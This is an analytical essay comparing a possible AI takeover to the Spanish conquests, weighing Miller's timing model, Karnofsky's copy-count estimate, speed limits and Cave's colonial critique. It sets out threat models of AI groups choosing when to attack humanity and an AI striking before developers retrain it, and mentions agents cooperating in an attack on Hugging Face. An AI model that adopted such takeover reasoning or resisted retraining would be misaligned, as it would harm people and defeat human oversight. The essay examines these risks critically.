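An escaped AI would not diverge from humanity just by copying itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that copies its weights file produces a perfect copy. Darwinian evolution needs small inherited differences for selection to act on, so a million identical copies would be no further from their makers than the original was. The paper studies another kind of reproduction, in which a model writes a "genome" containing the code that builds and trains its offspring and the content the offspring learns from. The offspring must then write the genome in turn. The experiments began with models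 of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, small enough to rebuild in every generation. Llama 3.1 405B is more than 300,000 times larger than the largest of them.

A separate lineage is more likely to begin inside the AI companies. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments for the companies building the next models. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As AI systems do more of the work, though, each generation has more influence on the next, and in principle one generation could eventually build its successor with little or no human help. AISI's letter to the prime minister said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

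Such successors would still need human electricity and chips. But their ancestors would increasingly be other AIs, and people might know little about why the newest ones behaved as they did. The Spaniards' separate past would then be a weaker objection to the analogy. This has not happened yet, because people at a handful of companies still decide which model to train next and can decline to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

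## Differences that would make AI more dangerous than conquerors

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, finds some hope in the comparison with Cortés. He argues that the Aztecs could have won if events had gone slightly differently. They had no realistic long-term chance against a determined European effort to colonize Mexico, so a patient conqueror might have waited for Spain to grow stronger in the region. Cortés feared that another Spaniard might get there first, so he did not wait. His fear was reasonable, since two expeditions from Cuba had explored the coast in 1517 and 1518, and Narváez landed with a larger army a year after Cortés.

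Miller thinks AIs might face the same choice. He imagines several groups of AIs, each gaining power relative to humanity and hoping to rule. Data centres are valuable and lightly defended, so the first group to seize them would gain a lead over its rivals, but it would also start a war with humans that it might not yet be able to win. In an example with invented numbers, a group has a 40 per cent chance of beating humanity today and would have a 90 per cent chance in a year, but there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival takes over in the meantime. If the group waits, it has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a rival takeover and then a 90 per cent chance of beating humanity, which gives it a 36 per cent chance overall. It does better to attack now, which leaves humanity a 60 per cent chance of defeating it. A group with no rivals would wait, and humanity's chance would fall to 10 per cent.

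An AI might have other reasons to attack early. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reviewer with a background in social science and national security asks why Yudkowsky and Soares leave out any period in which an AI might attack and lose. The reviewer argues that an AI desperate to keep its current parameters may have to strike before its developers retrain it, while its chances are still poor. The reviewer adds that people often attack too early or overestimate their chances, and that an AI of roughly human intelligence might do the same.

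Cortés used terror to make people submit, most notoriously in the massacre at Cholula in October 1519. Miller thinks an AI that was unsure of winning might torture people for the same reason, whereas one that could easily overpower humanity would not need to. The AIs that people could defeat would therefore have the most reason to be cruel.

Defeating a hostile AI once might not be enough. The people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out in the summer of 1520, and within a year he was besieging them. The reviewer warns that after a failed AI attack, people might fix only the most obvious faults and carry on. Miller says his comparison assumes that efforts to give AIs the right goals have failed, that several groups of AIs have different interests, that some expect to fall behind the others, and that none improves so quickly that it soon overwhelms everyone else.

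### The Aztecs in "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares are least likely to accept the last of those assumptions. In "We'd Lose", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The chapter uses the Aztecs only briefly. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their best guess, that a superintelligence would attack with technology people had not thought possible: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, gives a version in which an Aztec warrior could not have made sense of "a stick where they point it at you and you die".

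Kokotajlo uses the Aztecs to argue that a modest advantage can be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an advantage so large that the losing side cannot picture the weapon, and Cortés is too mild an example of that. They also use the example of an ancient blacksmith learning to build a refrigerator. They don't claim to know which weapon an AI would use, and say that predicting it is a hard call.

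The gun is a poor historical example, since Spanish guns were few and slow to reload. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that surprise by strange technology has "usually" happened when groups with unequal technology meet. But surprise does not always decide the outcome. The Mapuche faced the same Spanish weapons and stayed independent for about three centuries. A superintelligence might have a much bigger lead, but then the Aztec case is weak evidence about it.

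Quirk defends the chapter against readers who reject it because one scenario sounds silly, arguing that an AI would have many possible routes to victory and only one would have to work. That is a good reply if the routes could fail for different reasons, but ten plans that each required months of unnoticed laboratory work could all fail if somebody were watching the laboratories.

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten, thinks its central story depends on an unexplained leap. In the story, an AI called Sable uses a new technique that makes it much cleverer when it runs on more chips, and it becomes dangerous before anyone notices. Alexander, who is worried about AI himself, expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a leap, they should have spent more time defending it. If Alexander is right, there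 could be a period in which an AI attacks and fails, as Miller hopes, but there may be no such period if a single AI leaps ahead. Nobody can tell from the events of 1519 to 1521 which is more likely.

### What held the conquistadors back

An AI would not need unimaginable weapons to be more dangerous than Cortés. The conquistadors had several limits that an AI might not have.

The conquistadors had human bodies and, for the most part, familiar human wants. They needed the same air and water as the people they conquered, so they had no reason to make Mexico uninhabitable. Some married into its ruling families. Montezuma's daughter Isabel had three Spanish husbands, and Cortés granted her the tribute of Tacuba, a large town near the capital. An AI does not breathe or eat. At the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's story, factories and power plants heat the Earth until the oceans boil, which the machines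 can survive and people cannot.

The claim that an AI would want so many factories is an assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that could always be satisfied a little better with more matter and energy. The semi-outsider reviewer replies that people have such preferences too, but that these conflict with their other preferences. The reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the back yard but doesn't spray, because pesticide would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. The reply is persuasive only if an AI has some other preference that protects people, as the reviewer's wish to spare the butterflies happens to protect the mosquitoes.

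The conquistadors also needed workers. The Spanish Crown rewarded them with encomiendas, which granted them the tribute and labour of particular towns. An encomienda was worth very little if the town was empty, so the conquistadors had a selfish reason to keep people alive. But this incentive protected people only weakly. On Hispaniola, overwork, violence and disease killed most of the Indigenous Taíno within a few decades, and the Spaniards bought enslaved Africans to replace them.

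Today's AI systems need people at least as much as conquerors did. The claim that a later AI could do without them assumes robots that nobody has built yet. Even Sable avoids killing everyone at first, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It releases a mild virus that later causes cancer, and people give it more and more computing power to find cures. It stops needing people once it has enough robots or has invented nanotechnology. Alexander finds this plot needlessly dramatic. He expects investors to compete to build automated factories, and companies to hand AI control of much of the economy because it makes business sense. If so, people themselves would end AI's dependence on humans, and with it this protection.

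Religion and law also put some limits on the conquest. Bartolomé de las Casas gave up his encomienda in Cuba, became a Dominican friar and spent about fifty years pleading with the Crown on behalf of Indigenous people. The New Laws of 1542 banned their enslavement and stopped settlers from passing encomiendas on to their heirs. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and the Crown dropped the ban on inheritance in 1545. A few months later, the rebels killed the viceroy who had tried to enforce the laws. Las Casas had once proposed bringing in enslaved Africans to spare Indigenous workers, a proposal he later regretted. These limits came late and did not cover many of the victims, but they existed because some Spaniards believed that the conquered had souls and the settlers could not ignore the king entirely.

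An AI that had taken over the world would have no king above it. That it would also have no scruples is an assumption, and there is some evidence against it. Developers train AI systems to refuse cruel requests, whereas the king of Spain could not train Cortés. Some agents also refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. If Miller's competing groups existed, one of them might plead for humanity, as Las Casas did for Native Americans. But Las Casas had no army and depended on a ruler who was willing to listen.

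### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The conquistadors' most obvious limit was their small number, and reinforcements from Spain were weeks away by sea. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs might soon become numerous.

Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would attack. He asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason", people kept designing AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity. He also doesn't rely on superintelligence, only on an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ operations, and that a copy needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second:

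10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

An AI's developer could run about 300 million copies of it for a year with as much computation as its training took. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel and about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky thinks the copies could then earn money and rent more computers, which could quickly increase their number to billions.

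Developers can already run many copies of a model, as OpenAI did when it launched tens of thousands of agents for one evaluation, so this difference from the conquistadors is established. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is a guess based on other guesses. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate for that number alone would reduce the population to 30 million. He says the report's central assumptions together would give a larger population than his, though human-level AI would also arrive later.

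The argument also assumes that the copies cooperate. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to work together. Miller assumes that the AIs would fight one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit both descriptions, since hundreds cooperated while others objected or got in the way.

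Karnofsky compares the risk from AI to civil war rather than conquest. Rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to rise together, and then peace can turn into war quickly. He imagines AIs doing useful work throughout the economy, perhaps operating vehicles and military drones, and mostly behaving well until such a chance comes. People would see some warnings but might not act on them in time.

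Karnofsky thinks that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should already be worried, even before asking why AIs would want to. His numbers support only that modest conclusion, because they don't cover whether AIs would try.

### What faster thinking would change

Cortés took Tenochtitlan about 28 months after landing in Mexico, and the conquest of the Incas took 40 years. An AI that thought 50 times faster than a person, for example, could do 28 months of human thinking in 17 days, and 40 years of it in less than ten months.

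Yudkowsky and Soares consider much higher speeds possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* notes that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations to match one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person, and so do about 190 years of human thinking in a week. Their claim is about what physics allows, and they don't claim to know how many operations simulating a neuron would really take.

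Running more copies of an AI and running each copy faster both take computing power, so the same computers cannot provide both advantages in full. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* explains that a company could run fewer copies to make each one faster, with some loss of efficiency. Without that loss, Karnofsky's 300 million copies at human speed would become 6 million copies at 50 times human speed.

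Faster thinking also does not make everything else faster. Suppose a project consists partly of thinking and partly of physical work, such as building, shipping and waiting for experiments, and that only the thinking speeds up:

new duration = old duration × (physical share + thinking share ÷ speed-up)

The table applies this to a project that takes people 28 months.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Duration with thinking 50 times faster | Duration with thinking 10,000 times faster |
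|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.3 months | 25.2 months |
| 50% | 14.3 months | 14.0 months |
| 90% | 3.3 months | 2.8 months |

Going from 50 to 10,000 times human speed makes little difference in any row, because the physical work soon takes up nearly all the remaining time. Much of Cortés's campaign was physical. His men marched, waited for allies, and built boats in Tlaxcala that porters carried over the mountains to the lake. If he had thought 50 times faster but followed the same plan, he would not have finished much sooner.

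A faster thinker might have found a better plan, though. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilization of brilliant minds running 10,000 times faster than ours. These minds would spend most of their time waiting for experimental results, so they would look for ways to shorten the wait. In some cases they could skip the tests by building a device that worked whichever of their ten best guesses was true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people steadily removing bottlenecks. The project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and machines can now sequence a human genome in about a day. That improvement was enormous but took decades, so the example supports both sides.

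It is unclear how far an AI could shorten such delays. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to work out how much sooner AIs could develop something like nanotechnology if they worked a hundred times faster than people, and notes that little such work exists. Until someone does this work, the claim that an AI would quickly invent a decisive weapon is an assumption.

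Hacking and persuasion need much less physical work, so faster thinking would help more there. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between the first message on the rebuilt message board and a security alert. At 50 times human speed, the agents could have done a year and a half of thinking in that time, although they still would have had to wait for other computers to respond and for people to be fooled.

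A fast AI takeover would also leave the defenders less time to learn. The Incas and the Mapuche had time to start using Spanish horses, which they could not have done if the conquest had taken a few weeks. This is probably the strongest reason to think that the comparison with Cortés understates the danger of an AI takeover. It assumes that an AI could finish the takeover quickly, which is harder than thinking quickly.

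### Defenders with AI of their own

Some of the Maya, unlike the Aztecs, had someone on their side who had grown up among Spaniards. Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spanish sailor shipwrecked off Yucatán in 1511, married a Maya woman and refused to join Cortés in 1519. Spaniards later blamed him for teaching the Maya how to fight them, though nearly everything known about him comes from Spanish accounts. People defending themselves against an AI could have many more such helpers, since governments, banks and security companies can use AI too. If the defenders' AI also thought 50 times faster than a person, it too could do about a year's worth of human thinking in a week.

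According to Johnson, the philosopher William MacAskill objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a sudden leap because, if AI improves gradually, people can use earlier systems to help make more powerful ones safe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the use of AI to improve society's reasoning as one of the challenges of very rapid progress, alongside the risk of takeover. Better reasoning might be what the Aztecs' successors lacked most when, a few months after expelling Cortés, they had still failed to unite their neighbours against him.

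The need for physical work can favour either humans or the AI. If an AI must build factories before it attacks, people have time to find them, and people can disconnect a data centre without inventing anything. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions. In the Sable story, the defenders have to wait for laboratories and clinics.

People can also slow down their own defence. If a defending AI thinks 50 times faster than a person, waiting an hour for someone to approve a countermeasure is like a person waiting two days. The defenders could avoid the delay by letting the AI act alone, but then they would have to trust it, and Karnofsky warns that the AIs people rely on for help might be working with the attackers. MacAskill's proposal therefore depends on the earlier systems being trustworthy, even if the later ones are not.

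### Adding up the differences

Some differences between an AI and a conquistador make a takeover look more likely, and others make it look less likely. Their net effect depends on how much each one matters, so counting them is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's ability to copy itself doubles the odds of a successful takeover and that its speed doubles them again. If people's control of electricity and chips then cuts the odds to a third, they end up about 1.3 times the original odds. If it cuts them to a tenth, they end up 0.4 times the original odds. The history of the conquests cannot supply any of these numbers, because conquistadors could not copy themselves and did not depend on their enemies for electricity.

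The effect of an AI's attitude to risk can also depend on how sure it is of winning. MacAskill imagines a powerful AI that does not care about humans but dislikes risk, and so prefers a guaranteed share of resources to a dangerous attempt at takeover. Cortés, by contrast, took large risks, such as destroying his own ships. The cautious AI might bargain with people for as long as they could threaten it, which would make them safer than the Aztecs were. But if it became sure of winning, its caution would no longer deter it from a takeover.

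Someone who claims that AI would be more dangerous than Cortés needs evidence about AI. Karnofsky tries to supply it by estimating computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on their view of what a superintelligence could invent. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its makers. He still wants people to stop building one, whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and his argument for stopping does not depend on the Aztec analogy.

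## Fear of superintelligence as a colonial fear

Many people who imagine a being cleverer than themselves think of conquest almost at once. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, traces this reaction to the centuries Europeans spent claiming that superior intelligence entitled them to rule other peoples. He thinks anyone who grew up with that idea will expect a more intelligent machine to rule them in turn.

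### From Aristotle to the intelligence test

Cave begins in ancient Greece, where Plato made the then-radical proposal that philosophers should be kings. A generation later, his pupil Aristotle used differences in mental ability to defend the society he lived in. He claimed that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that a person without reason is "a slave by nature". He ranked people who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies, men above women, and humans above other animals. He also held that the lower ranks were better off with a master.

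In Cave's account, Christians valued piety more than cleverness for most of the next two thousand years, and kings based their authority on birth or the will of God. He dates the revival of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century. Republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule, which Thomas Jefferson later found in a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonial powers wanted to justify taking other people's land, and could say that the owners were not intelligent enough to govern themselves. They treated European ships and guns as proof of superior intelligence, although the conquerors had merely inherited them.

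The revival began earlier in Spain. In 1550 Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin, defended the conquests in the Americas in a debate with Las Casas at Valladolid, arguing that the Indigenous peoples were natural slaves. His argument strengthens Cave's case because it connects Aristotle's ranking directly to the people Cortés and Pizarro had conquered.

Nineteenth-century scientists looked for numbers to support the ranking. They first measured skulls, but the measurements did not support it. In an 1869 book, Francis Galton then tried to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by breeding. In France in 1905, Alfred Binet devised the first test resembling a modern IQ test, to find children who needed special teaching. In the United States, Lewis Terman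 of Stanford, an active eugenicist, turned it into a scale for ranking everyone. He predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. In 1923, Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank "Nordic" people highest and Black Americans lowest. According to Cave, his work contributed to immigration laws that kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as Nazism was growing. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

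Cave's subject is how people use the word "intelligence". He takes no position on the modern science of intelligence, and says that this history does not discredit it. In *Intelligence*, a popular essay on the same theme, he writes that calling someone intelligent is always also a judgement on "what they are permitted to do".

### The step from intelligence to mastery

If intelligence gives its owner the right to rule, a machine more intelligent than any human has a claim to rule everyone. Cave finds it understandable that people whose background includes this belief fear that intelligent machines will enslave them. He thinks the fear should be strongest among privileged white men, whose position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. In his view, a powerful AI would force them to give up either their position or the belief that justified it.

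But they could escape the dilemma by holding that intelligence brings power without any right to it. Russell, for instance, urged people not to cede control to a more powerful species, which would make no sense if he thought that species ought to be in charge. Aristotle's claim was about who should rule, whereas Russell and Karnofsky are discussing who could, so a person can reject Aristotle's claim completely and still worry about a machine that is better than people at achieving its goals.

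Cave is more persuasive when he questions the assumption that human achievement comes from intelligence alone. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote in their 2014 essay that "everything that civilization has to offer" comes from human intelligence. Cave replies that eighteenth-century writers credited industriousness and frugality, and that even Galton thought great achievement also required zeal and hard work. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who lists leadership, charisma and "social adroitness" among the valuable things that intelligence tests do not measure. Kokotajlo credits Cortés with abilities like these, so a machine with a very high IQ might still be bad at conquest.

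Cave's objection counts against anyone who sees an AI do well at mathematics and concludes that it will soon be good at politics. This inference relies on the idea of intelligence as a single quantity, which the early intelligence testers did much to spread. The objection does not defeat an argument about superintelligence in the full sense, which would include skill at persuasion and leadership.

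### Wells's Martians and the Tasmanians

Cave mentions H. G. Wells only in a parenthesis, where he says that *The War of the Worlds* (1898) makes the same connection between intelligence and mastery, with aliens in place of AI. The novel mostly supports this reading. Its Martians have "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", and humans must seem as lowly to them as monkeys and lemurs seem to us.

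Wells also gives the Martians a motive unrelated to their intelligence. Their planet is cooling, its oceans have shrunk, and they need somewhere warmer to live. He writes that necessity has sharpened their minds and "hardened their hearts". They go to war because they need the Earth, and their low opinion of its inhabitants removes any scruples. This makes them more like the AI in an argument from instrumental convergence than like Aristotle's natural masters.

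Wells then asks his readers not to judge the invaders too harshly. He reminds them of the bison and the dodo, and says that European immigrants exterminated the Tasmanians in fifty years. He asks whether we are such "apostles of mercy" that we could complain if the Martians fought in the same spirit. The Tasmanian example may have been part of the idea from the start. Wells's brother Frank suggested the idea for the book, and Wells recalled years later that they had perhaps been talking about Tasmania at the time.

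The British clergyman Frederic Farrar had earlier used the Tasmanians to make the opposite point. He wrote that "primitive peoples" had not added "one iota" to the world's knowledge. In a passage that Cave quotes, the historian Michael Adas explains that this supposed backwardness served to justify destroying such peoples, including the Tasmanians. Wells used that destruction to accuse the British, but his example shows that a writer who uses a conquest analogy to attack colonialism can still disrespect the colonized. While condemning the killing, he calls the Tasmanians one of humanity's "inferior races" and mentions their "human likeness", as if they only resembled people.

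He was also wrong to say that no Aboriginal Tasmanians were left. Violence, forced removal and disease killed most of them within a few decades of British settlement in 1803, but some survived, and their descendants live in Tasmania today. In 1899, the year after the book came out, Fanny Cochrane Smith, an Aboriginal Tasmanian woman, recorded songs in her people's language on wax cylinders. The belief that her people had died out made it easier for later governments to ignore their descendants' claims to land and recognition.

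The novel also departs from the conquest of Mexico in its ending. The Martians have no immunity to the Earth's bacteria, which kill them just as they are winning, whereas in Mexico the invaders had the immunity. Wells's ending is closer to the history of West Africa, where malaria and yellow fever kept most Europeans near the coast until the nineteenth century.

### Whether the origin of a fear matters

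Cave could be right about why people fear superintelligence, and a superintelligence could still be a threat. For example, a man may fear the sea only because his grandmother told him stories about drowning, and the current off his beach may still be dangerous. Cave does not deny this, and claims that the history makes the fear "easier to understand".

The origin of a fear matters when someone offers the fear itself as evidence. If people brought up to link intelligence with mastery would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, the likelihood ratio of their fear would be about 1, and the number of worried people would not be evidence for or against the danger. The signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement would then be much weaker evidence. Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies of an AI a company could run would be unaffected, because it can be checked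 without knowing anything about his upbringing.

It is also unclear whether Cave has found the right origin. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, explain the same fear by capitalism and social class. They start from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use technology against people. A company has to pursue profit or lose out to one that does, so even its chief executive is not free to stop. The machines it owns can then seem to have a will of their own. Blix and Glimmer apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make paper clips, turns the whole Earth into them. They think the story describes the endless pursuit of profit but mistakenly blames the machine's intelligence.

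Blix and Glimmer allow that the same nightmare may seem plausible to different people for different reasons. A scriptwriter on strike might dread AI because of wages, while a billionaire who sells weapons might dread it for another reason. If so, Cave's history might explain some people's fear but not others'. People might also fear AI simply because they have seen how humans treat less intelligent animals. These explanations all fit the fear about equally well, so the fear is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

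### Who worries

In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were those of "affluent white men". Cave thinks his account predicts this, and suggests that people outside that elite might worry less about new superior beings because they are already oppressed by people who claim to be superior.

Opinion polls don't fit that prediction well. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that 47 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women supported developing AI. Support was 59 per cent among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33 per cent among those with less than $30,000.

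Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea. The contrast between the United States and South Korea fits Cave's argument, since Aristotle's ranking had much less influence in Korea. Brazil could support or weaken his argument, because its people descend from colonists as well as from those they colonized and enslaved.

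These polls asked about AI in general, so respondents might have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos. The polls are better evidence against the idea that worry about AI is particular to rich white men than against Cave's narrower idea about superintelligence. To test his idea, a pollster would have to ask specifically about machines taking control and compare ethnic groups within one country.

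Crawford was also describing who was loudest, not who was worried, and Cave himself supplies a simple explanation for who was loudest. He cites a study which found that academic fields that prize raw brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans, and he reports that women held only about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft. If most of the prominent people in a field are affluent white men, so are most of those who warn about it and most of those who say there is nothing to fear. Yann LeCun belongs to the same group and is not frightened, which anyone who attributes the fear to threatened privilege would need to explain.

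Cave's suggestion that people who have lived under self-appointed superiors would be less concerned about superintelligence is a guess. The opposite is just as plausible, since they might have more reason to fear another one.

### Why imagined machines are white

In a second paper, *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and his Cambridge colleague Kanta Dihal argue that films, stock photographs and robot designers mostly present intelligent machines as White. They capitalise "White" when they mean the ethnicity and use lower case for the colour.

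Their examples include the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the android Ava in *Ex Machina*, all played by White actors. They found only one Hispanic robot in American film and television, Bender Rodríguez of the cartoon *Futurama*, and his voice actor is White. They also searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020. Many of the top results were abstract pictures of brains and circuits. Two showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white in colour. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced many more white machines.

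Four pictures are not much evidence, and white plastic need not represent White people, since many household appliances are white. But people do assign races to robots. In an experiment, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues matched the colour of a small humanoid robot to the skin of Black or White people in photographs. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants gave the robot the matching race, and no more than 20 per cent said race did not apply.

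Cave and Dihal argue that White audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so imagine superior beings as superior versions of themselves. They reject the idea that film-makers simply make everything White by habit, since Western science fiction has often given aliens the features of other groups. Ming the Merciless, the villain of the 1930s *Flash Gordon* comics, is an East Asian stereotype from the planet Mongo.

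This fits the conquest analogy neatly, since a writer who compares AI to Cortés casts the machine as a European. But Ming is a problem for Cave's other paper. Cave and Dihal trace this would-be conqueror to the "Yellow Peril", the fear that East Asians would overrun the West. White readers at the time did not generally think of East Asians as their superiors. They could evidently dread conquest by people they looked down on, so fearing conquest does not require believing that the conqueror is more intelligent.

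Cave and Dihal worry about the effects of these images and say the effects need further study. Pictures of White machines could strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence and direct attention towards the risks that AI poses to middle-class White men, but neither effect would make a takeover more or less likely.

### Ali's thesis

Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University in Britain, proposes in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024) that we think about AI "as white supremacy", and not merely as a tool that white supremacists might use. By white supremacy he means a political system that has shaped the whole modern world, so he is not accusing individual programmers of bigotry.

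He was more cautious in earlier work, where he explored the possibility that talk of an AI apocalypse is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance. His argument depends on using "the world" to mean the order that Europeans created after 1492, with the West above everyone else. He suggests that when people in the West warn that the world may end, they are partly afraid that this order will end. He calls this anxiety "White Crisis". An earlier example is Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), which warned that white people were losing control of the world, at a time when many white people openly defended their supremacy.

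Ali connects this anxiety with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. Europeans once called themselves human and treated others as less than human. He argues that as other peoples successfully challenge that distinction, white people can restore it by becoming more than human while everyone else remains human. He says White Crisis contributes to transhumanism but does not claim it is the only cause.

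Some of this is suggestive, but it is difficult to see what would count against it. On Ali's thesis, a researcher who warns of extinction is expressing White Crisis and one who promises a technological paradise is offering the cure, so neither gives the thesis much support. A better test would be who benefits from the policies that worried people propose. Stopping the development of superintelligence everywhere would cost a few rich American companies more than almost anyone else, so it would be a poor way to preserve white dominance. Rules that let those companies keep their lead while preventing poorer countries from catching up would fit Ali's thesis much better.

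Ali goes too far when he says that the plausibility of an AI apocalypse should be judged politically, not scientifically or philosophically. Politics can help explain whose warnings newspapers print, but whether an escaped model could find enough chips to keep running depends on the model and the chips.

He also suggests that the greater danger may be technology that makes some people more capable than others, rather than machines that turn on everyone. This scenario is closer to the conquest of Mexico than most AI scenarios are, because the winners would be people with a home society and better equipment, which they might use as the Spaniards did.

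### Conquered peoples as an illustration

Someone who finds the fear of superintelligence reasonable may still dislike hearing it explained through the Aztecs. The Spanish conquest began a catastrophe that killed millions of people and still affects their descendants, and writers on AI retell it to make other readers worry about a different danger.

Kokotajlo's caveat that he did not mean "successful" as praise answers part of this complaint. In a discussion of his post, he brought up enslavement, the destruction of temples and the silver mines of Potosí, which he compared to hell on earth. He thought these made the conquest bad enough to serve as a picture of an AI takeover, so it would be hard to accuse him of admiring it. But he may still be using the victims to make a point about AI, even though he deplores what happened to them.

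People use many past catastrophes to warn of future ones, and they are not always wrong to do so. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament talk about Hiroshima, and few object, partly because survivors of the bombing told their own stories for that purpose. The objection to the conquest analogy is therefore strongest where Indigenous people appear in it but have had no say in how the story is told.

For a long time, the conquerors told the story of the conquest. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, quotes Toribio de Motolinía, one of the first Franciscan friars in Mexico, who wrote that Cortés's courage alone could fill a large book. Cortés's secretary and chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, soon began such a book, using Cortés's letters to the king as a main source. In a book like this, the Aztecs appear mostly passive while Cortés acts.

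A writer on AI risk who repeats the story that the Aztecs were too bewildered to resist insults them and gets the history wrong. The error affects the argument because it makes taking over a society look easier than it was. Kokotajlo's post does better than most in this respect, because it includes the Tlaxcalans' alliance with the Spaniards and Manco Inca's rebellion. One reader told Kokotajlo that the silver mines, though hellish, involved only a sliver of the population, and that the Spaniards never had the control over Mexico and Peru that the Nazis had over Poland. Corrections like this credit Indigenous peoples with the power they kept, but they can also sound like excuses for what the Spaniards did to them.

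Some Indigenous scholars object to treating catastrophe as something that has yet to happen. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher writing about climate change, points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and loss of ways of life that other people now imagine as a dystopian future. Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar, has written that his people have already seen the end of their world, and he calls what followed "postapocalypse stress syndrome". Neither was writing about AI, but the point also applies to an AI takeover, since outsiders have already taken lasting control of many peoples' lives against their will.

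Writers who fear extinction can reply that the Anishinaabe are still here to describe the end of their world, while an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to describe it. But this difference also makes the fate of the Aztecs a poor analogy for extinction. Writers who use the conquests to warn of domination can't make this reply, and could learn from reading people who know what domination is like.

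Lobo, for example, compares humanity's position with that of the Māori just before contact with Europeans. Hēmi Whaanga, who is Māori, describes colonization as still going on in his essay for the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*. The essay takes its question from Rangi Matamua, who asked at a gathering of cultural and technical experts in New Zealand whether AI was a revolution or a new colonizer for Indigenous peoples. Others there wondered whether an artificial intelligence could colonize anyone.

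Whaanga thinks colonization also works through language, schooling and the media. He quotes the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who argued that political control is never complete without control over how people see themselves. At least half of the world's languages may die out by the end of this century, and Whaanga asks whether AI will speed up the loss. An AI could contribute to this kind of colonization without being misaligned or even very intelligent.

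He does not discuss AI takeover or mention Cortés, so he neither makes nor answers the complaint about using conquered peoples as an illustration. But he compares AI with a colonizer himself, which suggests the comparison need not be offensive when colonized people make it about their own situation. He doesn't regard the outcome as settled. He wants Indigenous peoples to help write the global principles for AI, and notes that the existing codes rarely mention them.

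## AI companies as the colonizers

Experts in New Zealand wondered whether an AI itself could colonize anyone. Other critics keep the comparison with conquest but cast the companies that build AI as the conquerors. In this version, OpenAI, Google and their rivals are like the Spaniards, and AI is more like the Spaniards' ships and guns.

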